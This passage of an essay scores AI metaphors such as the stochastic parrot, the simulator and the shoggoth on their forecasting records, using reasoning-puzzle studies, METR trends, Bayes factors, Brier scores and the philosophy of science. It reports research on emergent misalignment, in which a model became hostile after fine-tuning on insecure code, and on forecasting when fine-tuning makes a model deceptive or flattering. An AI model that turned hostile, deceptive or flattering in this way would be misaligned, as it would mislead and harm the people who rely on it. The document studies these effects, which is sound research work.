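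Apple's next study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), drew more attention. It compared reasoning models with standard versions, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3, on steadily larger versions of four kinds of puzzle. On small puzzles, the standard models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but both scored zero on large ones. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models eventually meet the same fundamental limitations as standard models.

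*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that Claude Opus mostly wrote and Alex Lawsen published, objected that some of the puzzles had no solution, so the models could not have passed. It also objected that other puzzles required listing so many moves that the test could not distinguish "reasoning from typing". Lawsen later described the reply as partly a joke and acknowledged errors in it, but the point about unsolvable puzzles holds.

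Output length explains only some of the failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten. At ten tokens a move, listing them would take about 10,000 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000 in Apple's tests. The limit would start to matter at about 13 discs, but models were already failing at ten.

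Small slips are a more likely cause of the failures. If a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time and never corrects itself, it will solve 77 per cent of puzzles with eight discs, 36 per cent with ten and 2 per cent with twelve. This drop looks like a collapse in reasoning, even though the chance of a slip on each move is constant. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had copies of a small OpenAI model work out one move at a time and vote on it. The system solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The researchers had supplied the strategy, so the result shows only that this setup can remove the slips, not that the model could find the method. This leaves a narrower version of Apple's claim, that reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at writing out very long solutions unaided.

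Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University asked in August 2025 whether chain-of-thought reasoning is a mirage. They trained very small models from scratch to transform short strings of letters and write out the intermediate steps. The transformations shifted each letter along the alphabet or rotated the order of the letters. The models were almost perfect on combinations of transformations in their training data and failed almost completely on new ones. They also did badly on strings that were longer or shorter than those in training. A little training on the new kind of problem quickly fixed these failures.

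The result is solid for those models. The software engineer Sean Goedecke objected that it is weak evidence about large ones, because models that small, trained on a task that leaves no room to reconsider, never learn to notice an error or try another approach. To extend the claim to a large model, someone would have to specify in advance which problems lie outside its training data. Otherwise the claim cannot be falsified, because any success can be attributed to something similar in the data.

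### The defence from changed training

Defenders of the older metaphors can reply that the metaphors described models trained only to predict text, whereas current models are also trained by reinforcement learning. This defence is sound only if the people who used the metaphors were talking about prediction-only models, if prediction alone did not produce the reasoning, and if those people did not keep applying the metaphors to newer models.

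Bender and Koller, janus, and Shanahan and colleagues had all stated in writing, before reasoning models existed, that their claims applied only to text predictors. Chiang wrote about ChatGPT, which was already trained on human ratings, though not on problems with checkable answers. LeCun's argument covered any model that writes one token at a time, as o1 and its successors still do. The shoggoth drawing included post-training from the start, so its users cannot say that later post-training falls outside the metaphor.

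In 2022, training models to predict text did produce gains in reasoning. PaLM's jump on GSM8K came from a base model, as did the result that most surprised forecasters that year, Google's Minerva scoring 50.3 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems. Minerva was PaLM after further training to predict the text of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. It achieved that score by answering each problem many times and taking the most common answer. With a single answer per problem, it scored 33.6 per cent.

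DeepSeek's results show that reinforcement learning has mattered much more since 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. But researchers dispute how much of the ability was new. In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions hundreds of attempts at each problem. The trained versions were more likely to succeed on any one attempt, but with enough attempts the base models solved at least as many problems.

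A base model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts has an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Training can then make it solve the problem routinely. If the reasoning gains came mostly from this effect, the text predictor already had the ability, and the defence fails. But a lucky guess also counts as a success when only the final answer is checked, and developers have since used far more reinforcement learning, so the finding may not hold for 2026 models.

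Several people who used the metaphors also kept applying them to the newer models. Bender compared language models to a Magic 8 Ball two months after o1-preview came out, and in June 2026 she still described the parrot as a name for large language models that generate text. Marcus wrote in June 2025 that Apple's puzzle results might be a knockout blow for such models. Someone who uses a metaphor to deny that o1 or its successors reason cannot also excuse the metaphor's failures by saying it was never about those models. Marks and colleagues were more careful with the simulator view, asking explicitly how far post-training limits it.

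### Forecasts without a metaphor

Forecasters can also extrapolate from past results without any picture of what a model is. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four tests. *AI forecasting one year in*, his report on the results, gives their central estimate for MATH in June 2022 as 12.7 per cent, up from 6.9. Minerva scored 50.3 per cent, far outside the range they had considered likely. They had not expected models to pass 50 per cent until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that forecast surprisingly high. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, expecting 57 per cent when models reached 68, but overestimated it on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate manipulation.

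Google published Minerva on the day the forecasts came due. If it had published a day later, the best score on that date would still have been about 7 per cent, and the forecasters would have seemed too optimistic. Judging a forecast on a single date can therefore make it look much better or worse than it was.

Forecasts were better the following year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own estimates, with his reasons. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6 per cent, slightly below the middle of his range, according to *AI forecasting two years in*. He had correctly named most of the sources of improvement but forgotten that later models would train on more data. AI's olympiad results also surprised people. In discussions that began in 2021, the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at about 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more.

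METR's time horizons have been easier to extrapolate, if one picks the right trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 and 210 days for the longer record. Starting from one hour in March 2025, the faster rate gives 23 hours by November 2026 and the slower one gives 7.5 hours, while METR reported 27 hours. An early 2026 post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning took up more of the computing budget. Growth had not slowed by November, since doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth in a year.

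Ajeya Cotra's experience suggests that extending a trend can give a more accurate forecast than revising it later. In January 2026 she extended the trend and forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for a new Claude model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) then called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours. The November figure is close to her first forecast, though it comes from a different set of tasks. Her unquantified forecasts were less successful. She had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, but by the summer she wrote in *Hurtling through 2026* that this was already in doubt.

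A trend in test results may still be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their internal tasks. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI's tasks and 41 times too long for Google's. The two sets of figures do not measure quite the same thing, because staff hand over work that is less clearly specified than METR's tasks, and some of it may be impossible.

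## Scoring a metaphor whose users reinterpret it

Anyone can compare Cotra's forecast of 24 hours with METR's later figure, because both are in hours. "Stochastic parrot" has no fixed meaning, so people can decide after a result what they meant by it, often without noticing that they have changed their minds. The Algorithmic Bridge's *On the Dangers of Overused AI Metaphors*, an essay by a writer who leans towards the parrot side, describes how the phrase began as a compact argument that language models produce text without intending anything, and within about two years came mainly to show which side a writer was on, "like a flag". The essay makes the same complaint about the blurry JPEG and comparisons between ChatGPT and the human brain.

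### Ways to change what a metaphor meant

A *clarification* is a harmless reinterpretation because it brings out something the original wording already contained. For example, Bender replied that "stochastic" already allows for new sentences, and a reader in 2021 could have understood the word that way.

*Narrowing the scope* means saying that the metaphor covers fewer systems than its critics assume, such as only models trained to predict text. This is fair if the limit was written down before the result, as Bender and Koller's was, but not if someone adds it afterwards to exempt o1 from LeCun's argument.

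*Changing the subject* means replacing a claim about what a model does with a claim about what it is. A defender of Bender and Koller may respond to GPT-3's success at arithmetic by saying that the model still does not really understand numbers. That may be true, but it does not make their forecast correct, because the forecast was about whether a model would give the right answer.

*Denying the forecast* means saying that the metaphor never implied anything testable. Some readers of janus came close when they answered a critic by saying that the essay made no claims about the network's inner workings. The critic was right to ask what the word "simulator" then ruled out, because a metaphor that implied nothing about a result also can't be credited with predicting it. Still, such a denial can be true. One reader searched "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" for claims that could turn out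 false, found hardly any, and had to go back to the 2020 paper to find the one about arithmetic.

Experts in other fields defend themselves in similar ways. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. When their forecasts failed, these experts seldom concluded that they had misunderstood how the world works. They said that the conditions for the forecast had not been met, that an outside shock had intervened, or that the event had nearly happened or was merely late. Some said that politics is unpredictable, or that they had made the right mistake because the opposite mistake would have been worse.

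Any of these defences can be correct. The timing of Minerva's release showed that "it nearly went the other way" is sometimes fair. But Tetlock found that experts used such defences much more when they had been wrong than when they had been right. He had also asked experts in advance how likely an outcome was if their own view was correct, and how likely if the main rival view was, so he could calculate how far each result should change their minds. Those who had been wrong changed their minds by less than their own answers required. Experts also tended to remember giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they actually had.

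### What it costs to choose a reading afterwards

Tetlock's calculation uses the Bayes factor, which is how much more probable a result was under one hypothesis than under another. The calculation also shows the problem with choosing a metaphor's meaning after seeing the result.

Suppose a metaphor has two readings. On the strict reading, a language model can only repeat phrases from its training text, so it has a probability of 0.05 of solving a certain new kind of problem. On the loose reading, it can recombine what it has seen in any way, and the probability is 0.90. Nobody has said which reading they mean, and both seem equally likely. The metaphor therefore gives success a probability of

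0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.475

A rival view gives the model a 0.80 probability of success. If the model succeeds, the Bayes factor is 0.475 / 0.80, or 0.59, which counts against the metaphor. Someone who had thought the metaphor and its rival equally likely should now give the metaphor a probability of 37 per cent. But if the metaphor's users say they meant the loose reading all along, the Bayes factor becomes 0.90 / 0.80, or 1.125, so the same result counts in the metaphor's favour and its probability rises to 53 per cent.

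The users could have gained from a failure too, by choosing the strict reading.

| Result | Metaphor, both readings weighed | Metaphor, reading chosen afterwards | Rival | Bayes factor, both weighed | Bayes factor, chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.475 | 0.90 (loose) | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.125 |
| Failure | 0.525 | 0.95 (strict) | 0.20 | 2.6 | 4.75 |

If users choose how to interpret a metaphor after seeing the result, either result counts in its favour. No honest forecast can do this, because the probabilities of success and failure must add up to 1, and the users have in effect claimed 0.90 for one and 0.95 for the other.

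A defender of the metaphor might dispute the equal weights, arguing that most people always understood it loosely and citing what its users wrote before the result. But in this example, a success would favour the metaphor over its rival only if the loose reading had a weight of more than 88 per cent.

People may also move to the loose reading after a success, as long as they accept the loss and keep to that reading. Bayes' rule raises the loose reading's weight from 50 to about 95 per cent. The metaphor then gives the next success a probability of about 0.86, slightly more than the rival does, so its score begins to recover and passes the rival's with the sixth success in a row. Users who choose a reading afresh each time get the gain immediately without counting the loss.

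The Bayes factor compares two views of the same evidence. When a person has given probabilities for many yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the person gave to "yes" on question i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. People get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.21 on that question by answering 0.7, and 0.30 by answering 1.

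A Brier score requires stated probabilities, outcomes that people can settle without arguing over words, and enough questions for luck to average out. It compares people fairly only if they answered the same questions, because some questions are easier than others. A person who reasons from a metaphor can have a Brier score, but the five metaphors have none because almost nobody who used them gave numbers.

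### When a late explanation still counts

Philosophers of science have argued for nearly two centuries about whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting a fact than for accommodating one already known. In a lecture titled *Science*, Karl Popper (1957) described how he came to distrust theories that could explain everything. He gave the example of one man who pushes a child into water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. The psychologist Alfred Adler's theory explained both men's actions by feelings of inferiority. In Adler's theory, the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue.

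Popper contrasted this with Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity would bend passing starlight. If astronomers had found no bending during the 1919 eclipse, Einstein's theory would have failed. Popper concluded that confirmations should count only when they come from risky predictions like this one. He also warned that people can always save a failed theory by adding an assumption or reinterpreting its words, but that the theory becomes less scientific each time. In his account, followers of Marx reinterpreted the evidence as well as the theory. People reinterpret evidence in much the same way when they call a model's success on a test of understanding "cheating".

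The simulator view resembles Adler's psychology in that it can explain opposite outcomes. After the training on insecure code, it explained a hostile GPT-4o as simulating a troll, but it could have explained a polite one just as easily as simulating a spy. One supporter has compared the view to the theory of evolution, because both are simple and nearly true by definition but have wide consequences. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026), a paper on how the predictability of words affects reading, recounts a similar complaint about evolution. If "fitness" just means success in reproducing, then "survival of the fittest" means only that those who reproduce most reproduce most. Popper called natural selection a "metaphysical research programme" for this reason, though he later withdrew the charge that it was untestable.

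Both cases can be fixed by identifying the cause separately from the effect it is supposed to explain. If "the character" means whoever would have written what the model wrote, the simulator view fits any output. Andreas avoided this with his imaginary encyclopedia, where a probe identified the type of author before the network had finished the article, so a researcher could then check whether the rest of the article suited that author.

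A story can pass Popper's test and still explain little. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites the Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter visits Hades. The myth is testable because it implies that winter arrives everywhere at once, which is false. But one could replace Demeter with another goddess, or grief with anger, and keep the same predictions. The shoggoth drawing has the same weakness. A drawing of a wild horse under a parade saddle would make the same prediction about how easily fine-tuning undoes an assistant's polite behavior, so if that prediction comes true, it doesn't favor the monster over the horse.

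In his 1973 radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Imre Lakatos argued that Popper was too hasty. Scientists often keep a theory that the facts seem to contradict, and they can be right to do so. When a planet strays from its calculated path, a follower of Newton may assume that an unknown planet is pulling it. This assumption protects Newton's theory, but astronomers can also use it to work out where to look for the new planet. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if such added assumptions lead to new facts, and degenerating if its supporters only add assumptions "cooked up after the event".

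By this standard, Marks and colleagues' explanation of miscounted letters is better than their explanation of why Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 3 + 5 = 8. The first leads to a new prediction about better networks, while the second has so far protected the persona view without adding a new fact. Lakatos also advised leniency towards young programmes, because some take decades to produce results. The simulator view is four years old, so a few protective assumptions are not yet a reason to reject it.

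The philosopher John Worrall disagrees with Popper and Lakatos, who both stressed facts that nobody had known or expected. He holds that a known fact can strongly support a theory if it follows from the theory's central idea without assumptions tailored to that fact. For example, people had known since antiquity that planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. This still supported Copernicus's theory, in which we watch the planets from a moving Earth that sometimes overtakes them or is overtaken. Earlier astronomers had needed specially adjusted extra circles to explain the same motion.

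The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) uses the wave theory of light to explain the other half of Worrall's view. The wavelength of sodium light does not follow from the theory alone, but physicists can calculate it from the pattern of bright and dark bands the light makes after passing through two slits. The pattern then supports the version of the theory that includes that wavelength, but only for someone who already has other reasons to think light is a wave.

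Emergent misalignment offers an example of each kind. The supporter who estimated the troll's share based it on how often the model gave harmful answers, so that rate cannot also count as support. But the simulator view needs no adjustment to explain why fine-tuned base models behaved worse as "Assistant" than as "User_2", since all the training examples concerned the assistant. On Worrall's account, this difference counts as support even though it was already known when people proposed the explanation. The same is true of some effects that *Embers of Autoregression* derived from the training task after other researchers had reported them.

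Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), explain the danger of accommodation statistically. Data contain errors, so a theory adjusted until it matches every result will match the errors too, and will predict new results badly. This is overfitting. They rely on a formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict new data as

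log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose one theory has two of them and a log probability of −20, while another has six and fits better, at −18 (invented figures). The scores are −22 and −24, so the theory that fits the known data less well should predict better.

The argument applies to more than curves and numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hitchcock and Sober treat the adjustable assumptions of rival theories of the solar system in the same way, and Williamson applies the idea to philosophical theories in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023). Anyone who adjusted the autocomplete metaphor to explain why models failed at Apple's unsolvable puzzles would have fitted it to a mistake in the experiment.

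Hitchcock and Sober conclude that it does not always matter whether a theory came before or after the evidence it fits. People who can count the adjustable assumptions in two theories can compare them directly. Otherwise, a record of successful prediction is evidence that a theory does not overfit. A metaphor's assumptions usually can't be counted, because its users rarely list them, so its record matters more than an equation's.

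Having many metaphors to choose from adds to the problem. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has discussed a study that compared many childhood experiences with later behaviour, so that some correlations were bound to turn up by chance. If each of five metaphors independently has a 30 per cent chance of seeming to fit a random result, the chance that at least one will fit is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. An article claiming that a new finding supports the shoggoth should therefore count for less if its writer would have claimed support for the parrot just as readily.

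Some philosophers deny that prediction has any special value. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought that a prediction impresses people because whoever made it usually had good independent grounds, and that those grounds support the hypothesis equally well whether it was proposed before or after the evidence came in. This is a reason for a metaphor's users to publish their grounds. If they have not, a correct prediction is some of the best available evidence that they had any.

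One argument even favors accommodation over prediction. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that researchers who have predicted a result may be tempted to manipulate or invent data to match, whereas nobody could have produced the data to fit a theory that came later. A supporter of the simulator view has made a similar case about emergent misalignment, comparing Betley's team to early naturalists who had read Darwin and collected evidence for evolution without meaning to. This is a good reason to trust the data, but it does not show that the supporter would have chosen the troll over the spy before seeing the results.

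### Descriptions, warnings and sources of experiments

Scoring a metaphor on its predictions can seem unfair if its author meant it as a description, because a description should be judged on whether it is accurate and helps people understand its subject.

But people also use descriptions to decide what to expect. Marcus, for example, used the autocomplete description to explain why larger models would stay unreliable. A fair critic can accept the description and still score his forecast.

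Warnings are harder to score, because people can respond to a warning and so prevent what it predicts. A warning can also be right when the event is unlikely. Suppose a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £20 million that has a 10 per cent chance of happening. The expected saving is £2 million, so the precaution is worth taking even though the loss would probably not have happened. A single case without a loss does not refute such a warning. But if someone issues many of them, about a tenth of the losses should occur where nobody took precautions. If none do, that suggests the warnings were exaggerated.

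A metaphor that warns people of one danger may expose them to another. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that people who know little about language models and think of them as parrots may underestimate the models' abilities, which leaves them more vulnerable to the risks. There is some evidence that unflattering comparisons protect people in other ways. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, people who had watched a video presenting LLMs as machines were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. A person can be alert to a chatbot's mistakes but unprepared for its abilities, so anyone who defends the parrot metaphor as a warning should specify which danger they mean.

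A metaphor can also earn credit by suggesting good experiments, even if it doesn't predict their results. Lakatos valued a research programme's power to suggest problems and ways of solving them. The simulator view led Shanahan and colleagues to propose their test with twenty questions, which was useful whatever the result. The parrot metaphor's claim that models lack "any model of the world" was useful for the opposite reason, because it was definite enough for experiments such as the one on Othello-GPT to count against it.

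A metaphor should get credit for inspiring an experiment only if there is evidence that it influenced the choice of experiment, so the discovery of emergent misalignment does not qualify. This credit should stay separate from credit for forecasting, or supporters will count one success twice.

One could also measure whether a metaphor improves research choices. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a suitable task: a forecaster reads about two research ideas and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks. Carrying out both ideas shows whether the prediction was right. The study's own system chose correctly 63.6 per cent of the time on a set drawn from 35 ideas that researchers had carried out. If people who had learned the simulator view made better choices than others on the same pairs, that would be evidence that the view is a useful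 guide, whether or not it is true.

### A test that leaves no room for reinterpretation

The four questions about dates, holders, possible failure and rival views help to judge past statements. A new experiment could build the answers in from the start:

1. Take the wording of each metaphor from a dated text, and have a named supporter approve a list of auxiliary assumptions. If there are several readings, agree on their weights.
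2. Choose experiments whose results none of the participants know, preferably ones that nobody has run, and write down what will count as each outcome.
3. Assign people at random to learn one metaphor, to read a plain account of how developers train models, or to read nothing.
4. Ask everyone for a probability for each result, with a sentence on how they reached it.
5. Compare the groups' Brier scores, and apply any change to a metaphor's meaning only to later experiments.

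Evans's team carried out part of the second step when it surveyed other researchers before publishing on emergent misalignment. It would have learned more if it had also recorded how each researcher pictured a language model.

Supporters and critics would have to agree on the wording in the first step, which may be worth doing even if it persuades nobody. Rosenberg, Karger, Tetlock and colleagues (2025) had people with opposite views on AI risk work through their disagreements over several weeks, and the two sides ended almost as far apart as they began. But the protocol only requires supporters and critics to agree on what a metaphor implies, which is easier than agreeing on whether it is true.

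The plain account matters because almost any explanation can make people more confident. In the first companions experiment, 470 people each watched either one of the three videos, all under five minutes long, or none. Those who watched a video were more confident in their judgements about LLMs' mental capacities, averaging 4.95 on a seven-point scale, against 4.47 for those who watched none. An experiment that compared a metaphor only with no text could not separate the metaphor's effect from the effect of reading something.

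The plan for that study was to have at least 90 people in each group, enough for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. At that size, testing five metaphors, a plain account and a group with no text would require 630 people. The number of experiments matters as much as the number of people, because everyone forecasts the same results and a metaphor may fit them by luck. Someone who guesses on questions with two equally likely answers has a 17 per cent chance of getting at least seven out of ten right, but only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of getting at least 70 out of a hundred.

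Researchers have already tried parts of this. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) specifies that it tests a "strong" version of the parrot metaphor before presenting results from tasks that resemble invented languages. This prevents the version from being chosen to fit the results, but evidence against the strong version doesn't rule out weaker ones. The study covers relatively few models. It also illustrates why the tasks must stay private. During early trials, ChatGPT seemed to recall fragments of one of the rules weeks later. The researchers think it very unlikely that this material reached the models they went on to test, but they don't rule it out.

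*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has the most suitable questions so far. Each asks whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make one kind of bad behaviour, such as deception or flattery, clearly more common. The more than 5,000 questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of behaviour. To settle each one, the researchers gave the model 200 multiple-choice questions before and after the fine-tuning. They answered yes only if the rise in bad choices was statistically significant and larger than the change caused by harmless training.

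Leading language models were poor forecasters when Chen and colleagues simply asked them for a probability. The researchers measured how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the behaviour emerged than to one where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5. The leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, while the researchers' own system scored 0.80. In this system, a language model reads the dataset and rates how strongly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple formula then combines the ratings with how often the behaviour had emerged in weaker models trained on other datasets and how often the target model already showed it.

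The system's Brier score was 0.134, much better than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5. It also did better than someone who knew that the behaviour emerged in only about 22 per cent of the test cases and always answered 0.22. That person would score 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17.

The formula relied almost entirely on one rating, which measures how strongly a dataset pushes a model towards its worst kind of misbehaviour, even if the question is about another kind. Chen and colleagues included it because earlier studies had traced emergent misalignment to a broadly bad persona. The persona idea therefore helped forecast results for stronger models and new datasets that were not used to set up the formula. This is better evidence for the idea than another explanation of the insecure-code result would be. But the questions cover only fine-tuning on sets of about a thousand examples, and a multiple-choice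 answer is an imperfect guide to how a model behaves in conversation.

It is also unclear how much the simulator metaphor contributed to the success. Someone who believed only that bad training in one area spreads to others could have chosen the same rating without thinking about characters. Chen and colleagues did not give their forecasters any metaphors to compare. Other researchers could give the same questions to one group taught the simulator view and another given only the sentence "bad training tends to spread". If the two groups forecast equally well, the idea of characters would not have improved the forecasts.
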